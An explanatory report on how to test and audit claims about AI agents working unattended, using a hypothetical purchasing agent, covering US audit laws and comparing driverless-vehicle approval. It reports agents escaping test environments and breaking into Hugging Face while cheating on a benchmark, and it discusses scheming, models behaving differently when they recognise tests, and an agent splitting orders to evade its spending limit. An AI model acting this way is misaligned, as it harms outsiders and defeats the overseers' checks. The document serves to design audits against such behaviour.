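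Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) points out that they still employ people for physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found staff greeting customers and restocking shelves in the shop. An employee who notices forty boxes of candles can warn someone. If a trial doesn't record such warnings, evaluators will credit the agent with the staff's judgment.

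### Counting interventions

For each intervention, evaluators should record who started it, what the person did, and whether the task would have failed otherwise.

Anthropic's study of how people use its agents shows why the first two matter. A single total of interruptions and stops would mix rescues with ordinary conversation. The study sampled 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted Claude Code and 500,000 on which the agent stopped by itself. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, 17% were because it was slow or doing too much, and 5% were because people had changed their minds about what they wanted. When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 12% of stops were to request passwords or other access.

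The purchasing trial needs a rule for what counts as help. If the agent asks an employee which size of box they want, the answer completes the request and shouldn't count as help. But an order doesn't count as unaided if a buyer tells the agent which supplier to use.

Testers can estimate whether a task would have failed without help by restoring the agent to its state just before the intervention and running copies of it in a simulator. If eight out of ten copies send the order to the wrong address, the buyer's correction probably prevented a failure. But the estimate depends on the simulator, and a developer has an interest in calling help unnecessary. For a fitness claim, it is safer to count every order that received help as not completed alone and publish the estimate separately.

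OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, inside the company, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks (an invented figure), they would have completed fewer than 35% alone. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It doesn't say how many of the successful tasks would have failed without help, so the finding shows how its researchers worked with agents, not the most the agents could have done alone.

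A low count of interruptions can mean that the agent rarely needs help or that nobody is watching. Anthropic found that people interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns when they were new to it and about 9% once they had more experience, even though experienced users automatically approved actions more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. More frequent interruptions can therefore be a sign of better supervision.

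Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it harder to approve each step, so less human involvement doesn't show that an agent needs less help. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. This is reassuring about how people use agents now, but the data therefore contain little evidence about irreversible work, such as sending money to a supplier.

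Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The two figures together are better evidence than either alone, since users paying less attention wouldn't normally make more tasks succeed. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and it may have missed some of the same errors that users missed.

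Evaluators can measure a reviewer's attention directly by planting errors. Suppose they add 20 wrong orders to the ones a buyer has to approve, and the purchasing system blocks those 20 from reaching a supplier. If the buyer catches 6 of them, or 30%, and corrects 12 real errors in the same period, the estimated total of real errors is about 12 / 0.3 = 40. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, so evaluators should copy them from mistakes the agent has already made.

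### Realism and reproducibility

Nobody can repeat a trial on real work exactly, because prices change, staff leave, and customers learn how to get discounts. A benchmark avoids these problems by leaving out the conditions that make a trial worth running, so evaluators have to accept some loss of reproducibility. They can limit this loss in three ways.

Full logs let other people check the analysis even if they can't repeat the events. An outside assessor could decide that the agent caused a crash that the developer had blamed on the harness, and recalculate the result. The assessor could also replay the logged requests in a simulator, which would turn part of the trial into a repeatable test. But the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no analysis is certain to find everything important.

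Registered criteria are rules for success, exclusions and stopping that the developer files with an outside party before the trial. Without them, a developer whose agent lost money could claim afterward that the trial was meant to study customer service. Registering the trial also makes it harder for a developer to run five trials and publish only the best.

A developer can learn how much results vary only by repeating a trial. At 95% confidence, one success in one trial supports a success rate of at least 5%, three successes in three independent trials support at least 37%, and five in five support at least 55%. These figures count a whole trial, such as running a shop for three months, as one observation. A trial with 1,000 separate orders gives a much more precise success rate for the company where it takes place, but it is still only one observation about companies in general. A developer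 that wants to sell the purchasing agent widely should repeat the trial at companies with different suppliers and staff.

### A staged trial for the purchasing agent

The developer has predicted from simulation that version 3.2 will correctly complete between 985 and 999 of the first 1,000 real requests without help. In a staged trial, the prediction has to refer to the first 1,000 requests that the agent handles alone, and the developer should add this to the prediction before the trial begins. At about 400 requests a week, the trial takes four and a half weeks.

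| Stage | Requests | What the assessor measures | When the trial stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes and a buyer orders | 400 | Correct proposals, as judged by a second buyer who doesn't know whose order is whose | At the 10th wrong proposal, or the first harmful one |
| The agent orders after a buyer approves | 400, plus 20 planted errors | Wrong proposals, and planted errors that the buyer catches | At the 10th wrong proposal, the first harmful one, or the third planted error that the buyer misses |
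| The agent orders alone, up to $5,000 | 1,000 | Correct unaided orders, harmful orders, interventions, and employees who give up | At the 16th request not completed correctly without help, or the first harmful order |

The limit of ten wrong proposals allows for bad luck. An agent that gets 99% of requests right would reach it in fewer than one in 100 trials of 400 requests. An agent that gets only 85% of real requests right, as it might if the gap were as large as in τ-bench, would reach it after about 67 requests, before placing any orders.

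In the last stage, the 16th failure makes 985 correct orders impossible, so the simulator's prediction has failed and the assessor can end the trial early. An agent that is right 98% of the time has about an 85% chance of reaching 16 failures. The assessor also has to check the developer's two other predictions, about requests that leave out a detail and employees who give up on the agent. The agent's log won't show an employee who gave up and phoned a supplier, so the assessor should compare the requests with company card statements and suppliers' invoices.

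A buyer confirms each order with the supplier and records the result before correcting anything. The buyer doesn't tell the agent what the check found, because nobody would in normal use. Employees can complain to the agent as usual. The agent's memory returns to its starting state before each stage and then every five working days, as the claim specifies.

A harmful order pauses the trial but doesn't by itself refute the claim. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 orders on average, which the claim allows, has a 63% chance of at least one harmful order in the last stage. Once the company has found the cause, it decides whether to continue. If the developer changes the agent, the new version needs a new prediction and starts again from the first stage. The assessor publishes the interrupted trial too.

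Running 1,800 requests at $2 each costs $3,600 in computing, and checking the results at ten minutes each takes a buyer 300 hours. Even if the agent gets 992 of the last 1,000 requests right, the lower confidence limit on its success rate is about 98.6%, so the developer would still need the larger sample to claim 99%. The developer could draw more of that sample from the simulator for routine orders like those in the trial.

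## What an independent audit has to check

The purchasing agent's developer now has evidence to show customers: a simulated test of 2,995 requests with 18 wrong orders and no harmful ones, a benchmark score of 92%, and a trial on 1,000 real orders. The developer chose most of these tests, ran many of them, and will earn more if customers believe the results. An auditor has to establish whether the evidence is genuine and complete, and then whether it supports the claim.

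### The auditor's work, in order

An auditor first confirms that the developer tested the same agent that customers get. Most of this is easy, because the auditor can compare the tested tools, instructions, permissions and starting memory with a customer's copy line by line. The model is harder to check because its provider may have changed or compressed it, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that average scores may not reveal the effect of such changes.

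One way to check that customers get the same agent that was tested is to open an ordinary customer account, connect it to a dummy purchasing system, and send the same 300 requests to the customer's copy and the tested copy. If the tested copy gets 92% right and the customer's copy gets 83%, the gap is more than three standard errors, too large to put down to chance. Similar scores wouldn't prove that the two copies are identical, so the auditor should also compare details such as which suppliers they pick. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, recommends that thorough audits include statistical signatures of a model's behaviour for this purpose.

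An audit has to check that the test environment is isolated. In 2026, agents in several tests that developers believed were isolated reached real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and that Claude models got out of Anthropic's test environments and into outside organizations' systems. Such a failure harms outsiders and also invalidates the result, because an agent that found help outside the test hasn't done the task the score is meant to measure. The purchasing agent's auditor shouldn't rely on the developer's diagram of the simulator. A specialist should confirm from outside that no order can leave the simulator, monitor its connection while the tests run, and ask a few suppliers whether they received anything.

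The auditor then reads transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent read, wrote and did. An agent can place the correct order and still take a forbidden step along the way, such as opening another employee's email to find a price. The auditor should read all 18 failures and a random sample of the successes. If 3% of the successes include a forbidden step, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If only 0.5% do, the chance is 39%. An AI model can scan the rest, but the auditor first has to compare its judgments with human ones on a sample.

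Next, the auditor, not the developer, picks 200 of the 2,995 requests at random and reruns them. If the developer's reported failure rate is right, about one of the 200 should fail, and the chance of five or more failures is less than 1%. A rerun this small can expose invented or badly exaggerated results, but it can't confirm that harmful orders are rarer than one in 1,000. The auditor still depends on the full test for that figure.

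Omitted runs don't appear in the developer's results, so the auditor has to look for them in records that somebody else keeps. The 2,995 runs should have cost about $6,000 in computing. If the model provider billed the developer $14,000 for the period, the difference would pay for about 4,000 more runs. Those runs may have been harmless practice, or an earlier test that the agent failed. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar accounting for the computing power that large developers use, along with random samples of logs and protected channels for employees to report concealment. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

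Even when every record is genuine, the evidence may not support the claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work claim by claim, trying to verify or falsify what a developer asserts about safety. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, breaks one such claim into parts in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). To be confident that a model won't covertly subvert its own developer, the developer has to show four things:

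1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Someone would have detected subversive reasoning if it had occurred.

A clean test result supports only the second claim. The third also depends on the fourth, because a company with poor detection would see no attempts whether or not any occurred.

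The same approach works for the claim that the purchasing agent doesn't split large orders to avoid its $5,000 limit. The developer may report that a search of six months of orders found no splits. The auditor should plant ten split orders in a copy of those records and repeat the search. If the search finds only four of them, the developer's result is weak evidence that the agent doesn't split orders.

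### How much elicitation the claim needs

The International Network notes that elicitation, or bringing out an agent's ability, should reach a level relevant to the testers' objective, which isn't always the highest level possible.

To check a ceiling claim, testers have to draw out the agent's best effort at breaking its limit. Suppose they never see a split order in 100 runs with ordinary instructions. They then see 3 with a new prompt, 11 with a better planning tool, and 12 after another week of work. The small last increase suggests that more work on these methods would add little, though another team might find a better one. A developer that stopped after the first 100 runs would have reported zero. The auditor therefore needs the full record of what testers tried, and should spend some time trying to beat their best result. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need a version of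 the system without its safeguards to judge the worst case if those safeguards fail.

To check a fitness claim, the auditor needs the configuration customers will use. The developer may tune its prompts as much as it likes beforehand, provided customers get the tuned version, but it may not run the test at a higher reasoning setting than the product uses. If the claim's threshold is 99% and the agent gets 99.4% of orders right at the higher setting but 98.7% at the product's setting, testing at the higher setting would mislead customers by passing an agent that falls short in use.

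Too little elicitation makes an agent look less capable than it is, which helps a developer making a ceiling claim, that the agent can't exceed some level of capability. Too much makes it look more capable than it would be in normal use, which helps a developer making a fitness claim, that the agent can do a job well enough. The same test can support both claims only if testers run it once with thorough elicitation and once with the elicitation the agent would get in normal use.

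### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may recognise that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. This affects every kind of evidence except evidence from ordinary use, because the auditor wants to know what the agent does when it doesn't think anyone is checking.

A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In 2024 Apollo demonstrated that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings, and in 2025 it worked with OpenAI to measure how much the company's training methods reduced this behaviour. A lower rate of scheming after training could mean that the model has become less inclined to scheme or that it has become better at spotting tests, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

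Testers most often measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", which gives only a minimum estimate. The International Network cautions that a model can recognise a test without writing so, and calls measuring unspoken awareness an open research problem. It asks evaluators to report any awareness they see alongside the results.

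An auditor can supplement the search with two experiments. In the first, the auditor gives the model 500 real purchase requests and 500 invented ones and asks it which are real. If it is right about half the time, it can't distinguish them by their wording. If it is right 90% of the time, it could recognise the test, though it may not do so while working. In the second, the auditor runs the same requests with and without an obvious clue, such as a supplier called Test Company Ltd. If the agent splits orders in 9 of 500 runs without the clue and in none of 500 with it, recognising the test has probably changed its behaviour.

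Awareness weakens statistical conclusions in a way that the auditor can calculate. Suppose the agent recognised the test in a share *a* of *n* harmless runs and would have behaved perfectly in them whatever its normal habits. Only the other runs are informative, so the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of harm, 3/*n*, becomes about

3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*))

For 2,995 runs, the upper limit on the rate of harm in use is 0.1% if the agent recognised none of them as tests, 0.14% if it recognised 30%, and 1% if it recognised 90%. If it recognised all of them, the test sets no limit. The calculation assumes that the runs it did not recognise are typical, but they may not be, because staged fraud is the easiest part of the test to recognise and the part that matters most for harm.

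The trial on real orders is more valuable to the auditor than its modest size suggests, because real requests contain no clues that a tester left by accident. The agent might still notice something unusual about the trial, so its instructions and tools should match those in normal use.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor can draw only the conclusions that the available material permits. The table applies four kinds of access to the purchasing agent.

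| Access | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replies and placed orders | The agent did, or didn't do, certain things in these runs | How it reached them, and whether other runs went worse |
| Logs | Every step, bill and abandoned run | The developer reported its tests fairly | Unspoken awareness, and records the developer held back |
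| Inside the model | Internal activity, and versions without safeguards | A stronger limit on what the agent could do | What the developer and its customers do with the agent |
| Staff and documents | Interviews, incident reports and decision records | The company follows its own procedures | Deliberate concealment |

The purchasing agent's developer probably rents its model, so only the model's maker can grant the third kind of access. Lacking that access matters little for the fitness claim, because the auditor can check finished orders with suppliers. It matters more for a claim of general autonomy, which covers tasks that nobody has tried. Access to staff and documents is also important for that claim, because the auditor can use it to find task families that the developer tried and quietly dropped.

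Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
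| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

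At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI and could gain from more auditing, but Brundage and colleagues are frank about what the lower levels can't detect.

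The levels describe audits of whole companies, because testing a finished model misses much of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do evaluations inside AI companies, but the argument is sound for dangers that arise during development. A buyer of the purchasing agent needs a less extensive audit, because the claim about the agent covers only what one finished version does with office supplies.

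### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Developers usually pay for audits of their own products. Even if the contract forbids tying payment to the result, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. Commercial certification of agents has a similar conflict of interest.

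Some financial auditing rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Few companies build frontier models, and an auditor with six equal clients gets about 17% of its fees from each, so the limit may have to be higher for auditors of these companies. Many people who understand frontier models also own shares in the companies that make them, which is another threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and let others take part if they disclose their shares.

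Control over publication matters as much as payment. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader of such a report can't tell what the developer would have refused to approve.

### What US law requires

Illinois has the first US law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

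The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. It forbids making payment depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes any redactions and must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

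These audits check whether a developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. The developer must follow its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A company could therefore pass every year even if its agents made routine errors, such as sending orders to the wrong warehouse.

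California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify and how they can lose the designation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets auditors charge market-rate fees to the company they assess, but the fees can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

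The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of whether a company's internal controls meet state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may sell these audits. Registered auditors may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and seek a job there as soon as the audit ends, unless some other interest or relationship disqualified them.

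### The White House accord and the developers' pledges

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC adds that nobody has settled how to fund these evaluators, how much access they will get, or who they will report to.

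Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. They would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it has given METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*,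 Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that METR's six people can't audit a whole frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people can still investigate one claim well, provided their report states which claim they investigated and what they didn't examine.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI says they fulfil its commitments under the accord, which are weaker than what Altman promised. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.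 OpenAI disputes this. If other staff now hesitate to speak openly, evaluators will learn less from interviews, even if their formal access is good.

### Objections on security and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks from auditors. A stolen model could cost its developer a lot of money and help criminals, and privacy or export law may forbid sharing some material. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict controls. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, and different auditors can see different parts of the material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the auditor's tests from the developer and the developer's model from the auditor, but so far only on small systems outside commercial use.

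The Illinois bill allows similar restrictions, including limits on note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets but can weaken an audit, since an auditor who can't keep a copy of a log can't compare it with next year's. When a developer withholds evidence for a genuine security reason, the auditor can accept the reason and still narrow the conclusion to what the remaining evidence supports.

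Cost is the other common objection. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned the California State Assembly in 2025 that audits are expensive and that the auditing industry is still developing. The expense is small for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. The shortage of qualified auditors is a stronger objection, and may be one reason to give them until 2028.

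Even the cheapest frontier audit, AAL-1, would be out of proportion for the purchasing agent. It starts at about $300,000, while the harmful orders allowed under the agent's claim would cost one customer at most roughly $100,000 a year. But the agent is far simpler to examine than a frontier laboratory, and one audit can serve every customer who uses the same version in a similar way. Even a $300,000 audit would cost only $1,500 per customer if 200 customers shared it.

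## How driverless vehicles are approved

Customers can use an audit to judge how far to trust the evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent may work unattended. Each customer makes that decision about the purchasing agent, while governments make it about driverless vehicles. Governments have to decide with incomplete evidence, because deaths are too rare to measure before a vehicle goes into service. Regulators therefore rely heavily on how the manufacturer manages safety beforehand and what it reports afterwards.

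### Levels and design domains

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the automation does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or helps briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Stays alert, ready to take over at any moment |
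| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 2 systems are widely available, Level 3 vehicles are very rare and Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4.

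Nobody has to watch the road when a car is driving itself at Level 4 or Level 5. The two levels differ only in the conditions under which the car can drive itself. At Level 4, these conditions are called the operational design domain and can include roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A shuttle that circles one campus in dry weather and a taxi that crosses a city at night could both be at Level 4, so a buyer who knows only a vehicle's level knows little about what it can do.

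The purchasing agent's operating domain limits its claim in the same way. A claim of general autonomy is closer to Level 5, which manufacturers haven't reached even for the single task of driving.

A design domain protects people only if the vehicle detects when it is about to leave that domain. A robotaxi that meets thick fog can pull over and stop. Similarly, the purchasing agent could hold an order and pass it to a buyer, but agents have been poor at recognising which of their answers are wrong. Where possible, other software should check that the agent stays within its limits, for example by comparing each supplier with the approved list.

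### How many miles a safety claim needs

One way to show that a driverless car is safe is to drive it until its record is long enough. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how long that would take, using the zero-failure bound with miles in place of orders. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) miles without a death, or about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

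The same formula gives much smaller numbers for less serious failures.

| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if a fleet's death rate were similar to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles for even a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant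 difference.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Software updates make the problem worse, because no manufacturer would leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years of test-driving. The miles would come from many versions, and someone would have to judge how much the miles driven on older versions count as evidence about the current one.

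Showing that a car is dangerous takes far less driving than showing that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies checked and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system with that crash rate has a 95% chance of crashing at least once in its first 1,000 miles. A short test can therefore be enough to reject a bad system, but a crash-free result is weak evidence that a system is safe.

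### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo gathered most of its evidence after launch. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites company figures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

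*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. The researchers calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, matching Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers, though the study could have missed a real increase in the rarest types.

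The study did not test deaths separately, because it examined only outcomes common enough for statistical tests at that mileage. At the 2013 national rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, and about 2.2 in 200 million. Even zero deaths in 200 million miles would only rule out a rate above 1.5 per 100 million, which is higher than the human rate. Less serious outcomes can be tested with fewer miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries.

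IIHS, which car insurers fund, independently analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, or roughly 60% to 76% lower after allowing for chance variation in a count of 64. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, in a small sample, 4% higher in Austin, so a single average would be a poor basis for approving the cars in a new city.

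The result also depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes to count. Companies must report even fairly minor incidents, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Companies reported 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged, and IIHS judged that only 22% of them would normally have been reported to the police. The confidence range doesn't account for possible errors in that judgment.

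The choice of human benchmark can matter just as much. Waymo's safety page lists human rates for crashes with serious injuries or worse of 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.39 in San Francisco and 0.21 across all its locations. A company that drove only in Phoenix but used the overall figure would make human drivers there look about twice as dangerous as they are. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes two further peer-reviewed Waymo studies that try to adjust the benchmark for when and where the driving takes place.

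US federal rules require companies to report driverless crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any other company. Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but the mix doesn't show whether a company's cars crash more often than people do. Similarly, a customer who learns that an AI purchasing agent placed five harmful orders can't calculate its rate of harmful orders without knowing how many orders it placed in total.

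Crash rates also leave out other harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists driverless cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles.

### The United Nations rules

Regulators can't wait for 275 million miles of driving before they allow a car on the road, so they need other grounds for approval. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two texts. The first is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it and requires them to recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system. The second is a non-binding technical regulation for a wider group that includes the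 United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to put it into national law.

The binding text is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but under a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026), countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

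Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer and the authority each have work to do:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, meaning the procedures by which it finds and reduces risks from design through to everyday use. Auditors check it.
2. The manufacturer writes a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. It might claim that the car yields to pedestrians at night, argue that its sensors detect people from far enough away to stop, and give measured detection and braking distances as evidence.
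3. The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that its simulators and other test environments are credible.
4. The authority reviews the safety case, checks that the test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and can run confirmatory tests.
5. After approval, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports significant safety events. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety data.

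Gardner notes in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) that no single validation method is sufficient. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

That is a reasonable response to Kalra and Paddock's numbers, since no practical test could settle the death rate. But it relies heavily on the skill of the people who review the safety case, which comes from a company that wants approval. The safety standard is also loose. A draft of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, without favoring any approach. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the standard with different benchmarks. If one compared its cars with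 drivers in Phoenix and the other with drivers in San Francisco, their benchmark rates for serious crashes could differ by a factor of four.

### Who answers for the vehicle in the UK

Technical approval doesn't determine who is responsible when an approved car breaks the law or hurts someone. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this by adding a separate authorisation, licensing operators and regulating vehicles in use. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives.

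A person in the car who could take over the driving is called the "user-in-charge". Interface explains that this person isn't criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself, because responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. Responsibility can return to the user if the car hands back control with enough warning. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates victims promptly, without requiring them to prove what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

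The Act isn't fully in operation. Gardner wrote in July 2026 that the government still had to develop secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring.

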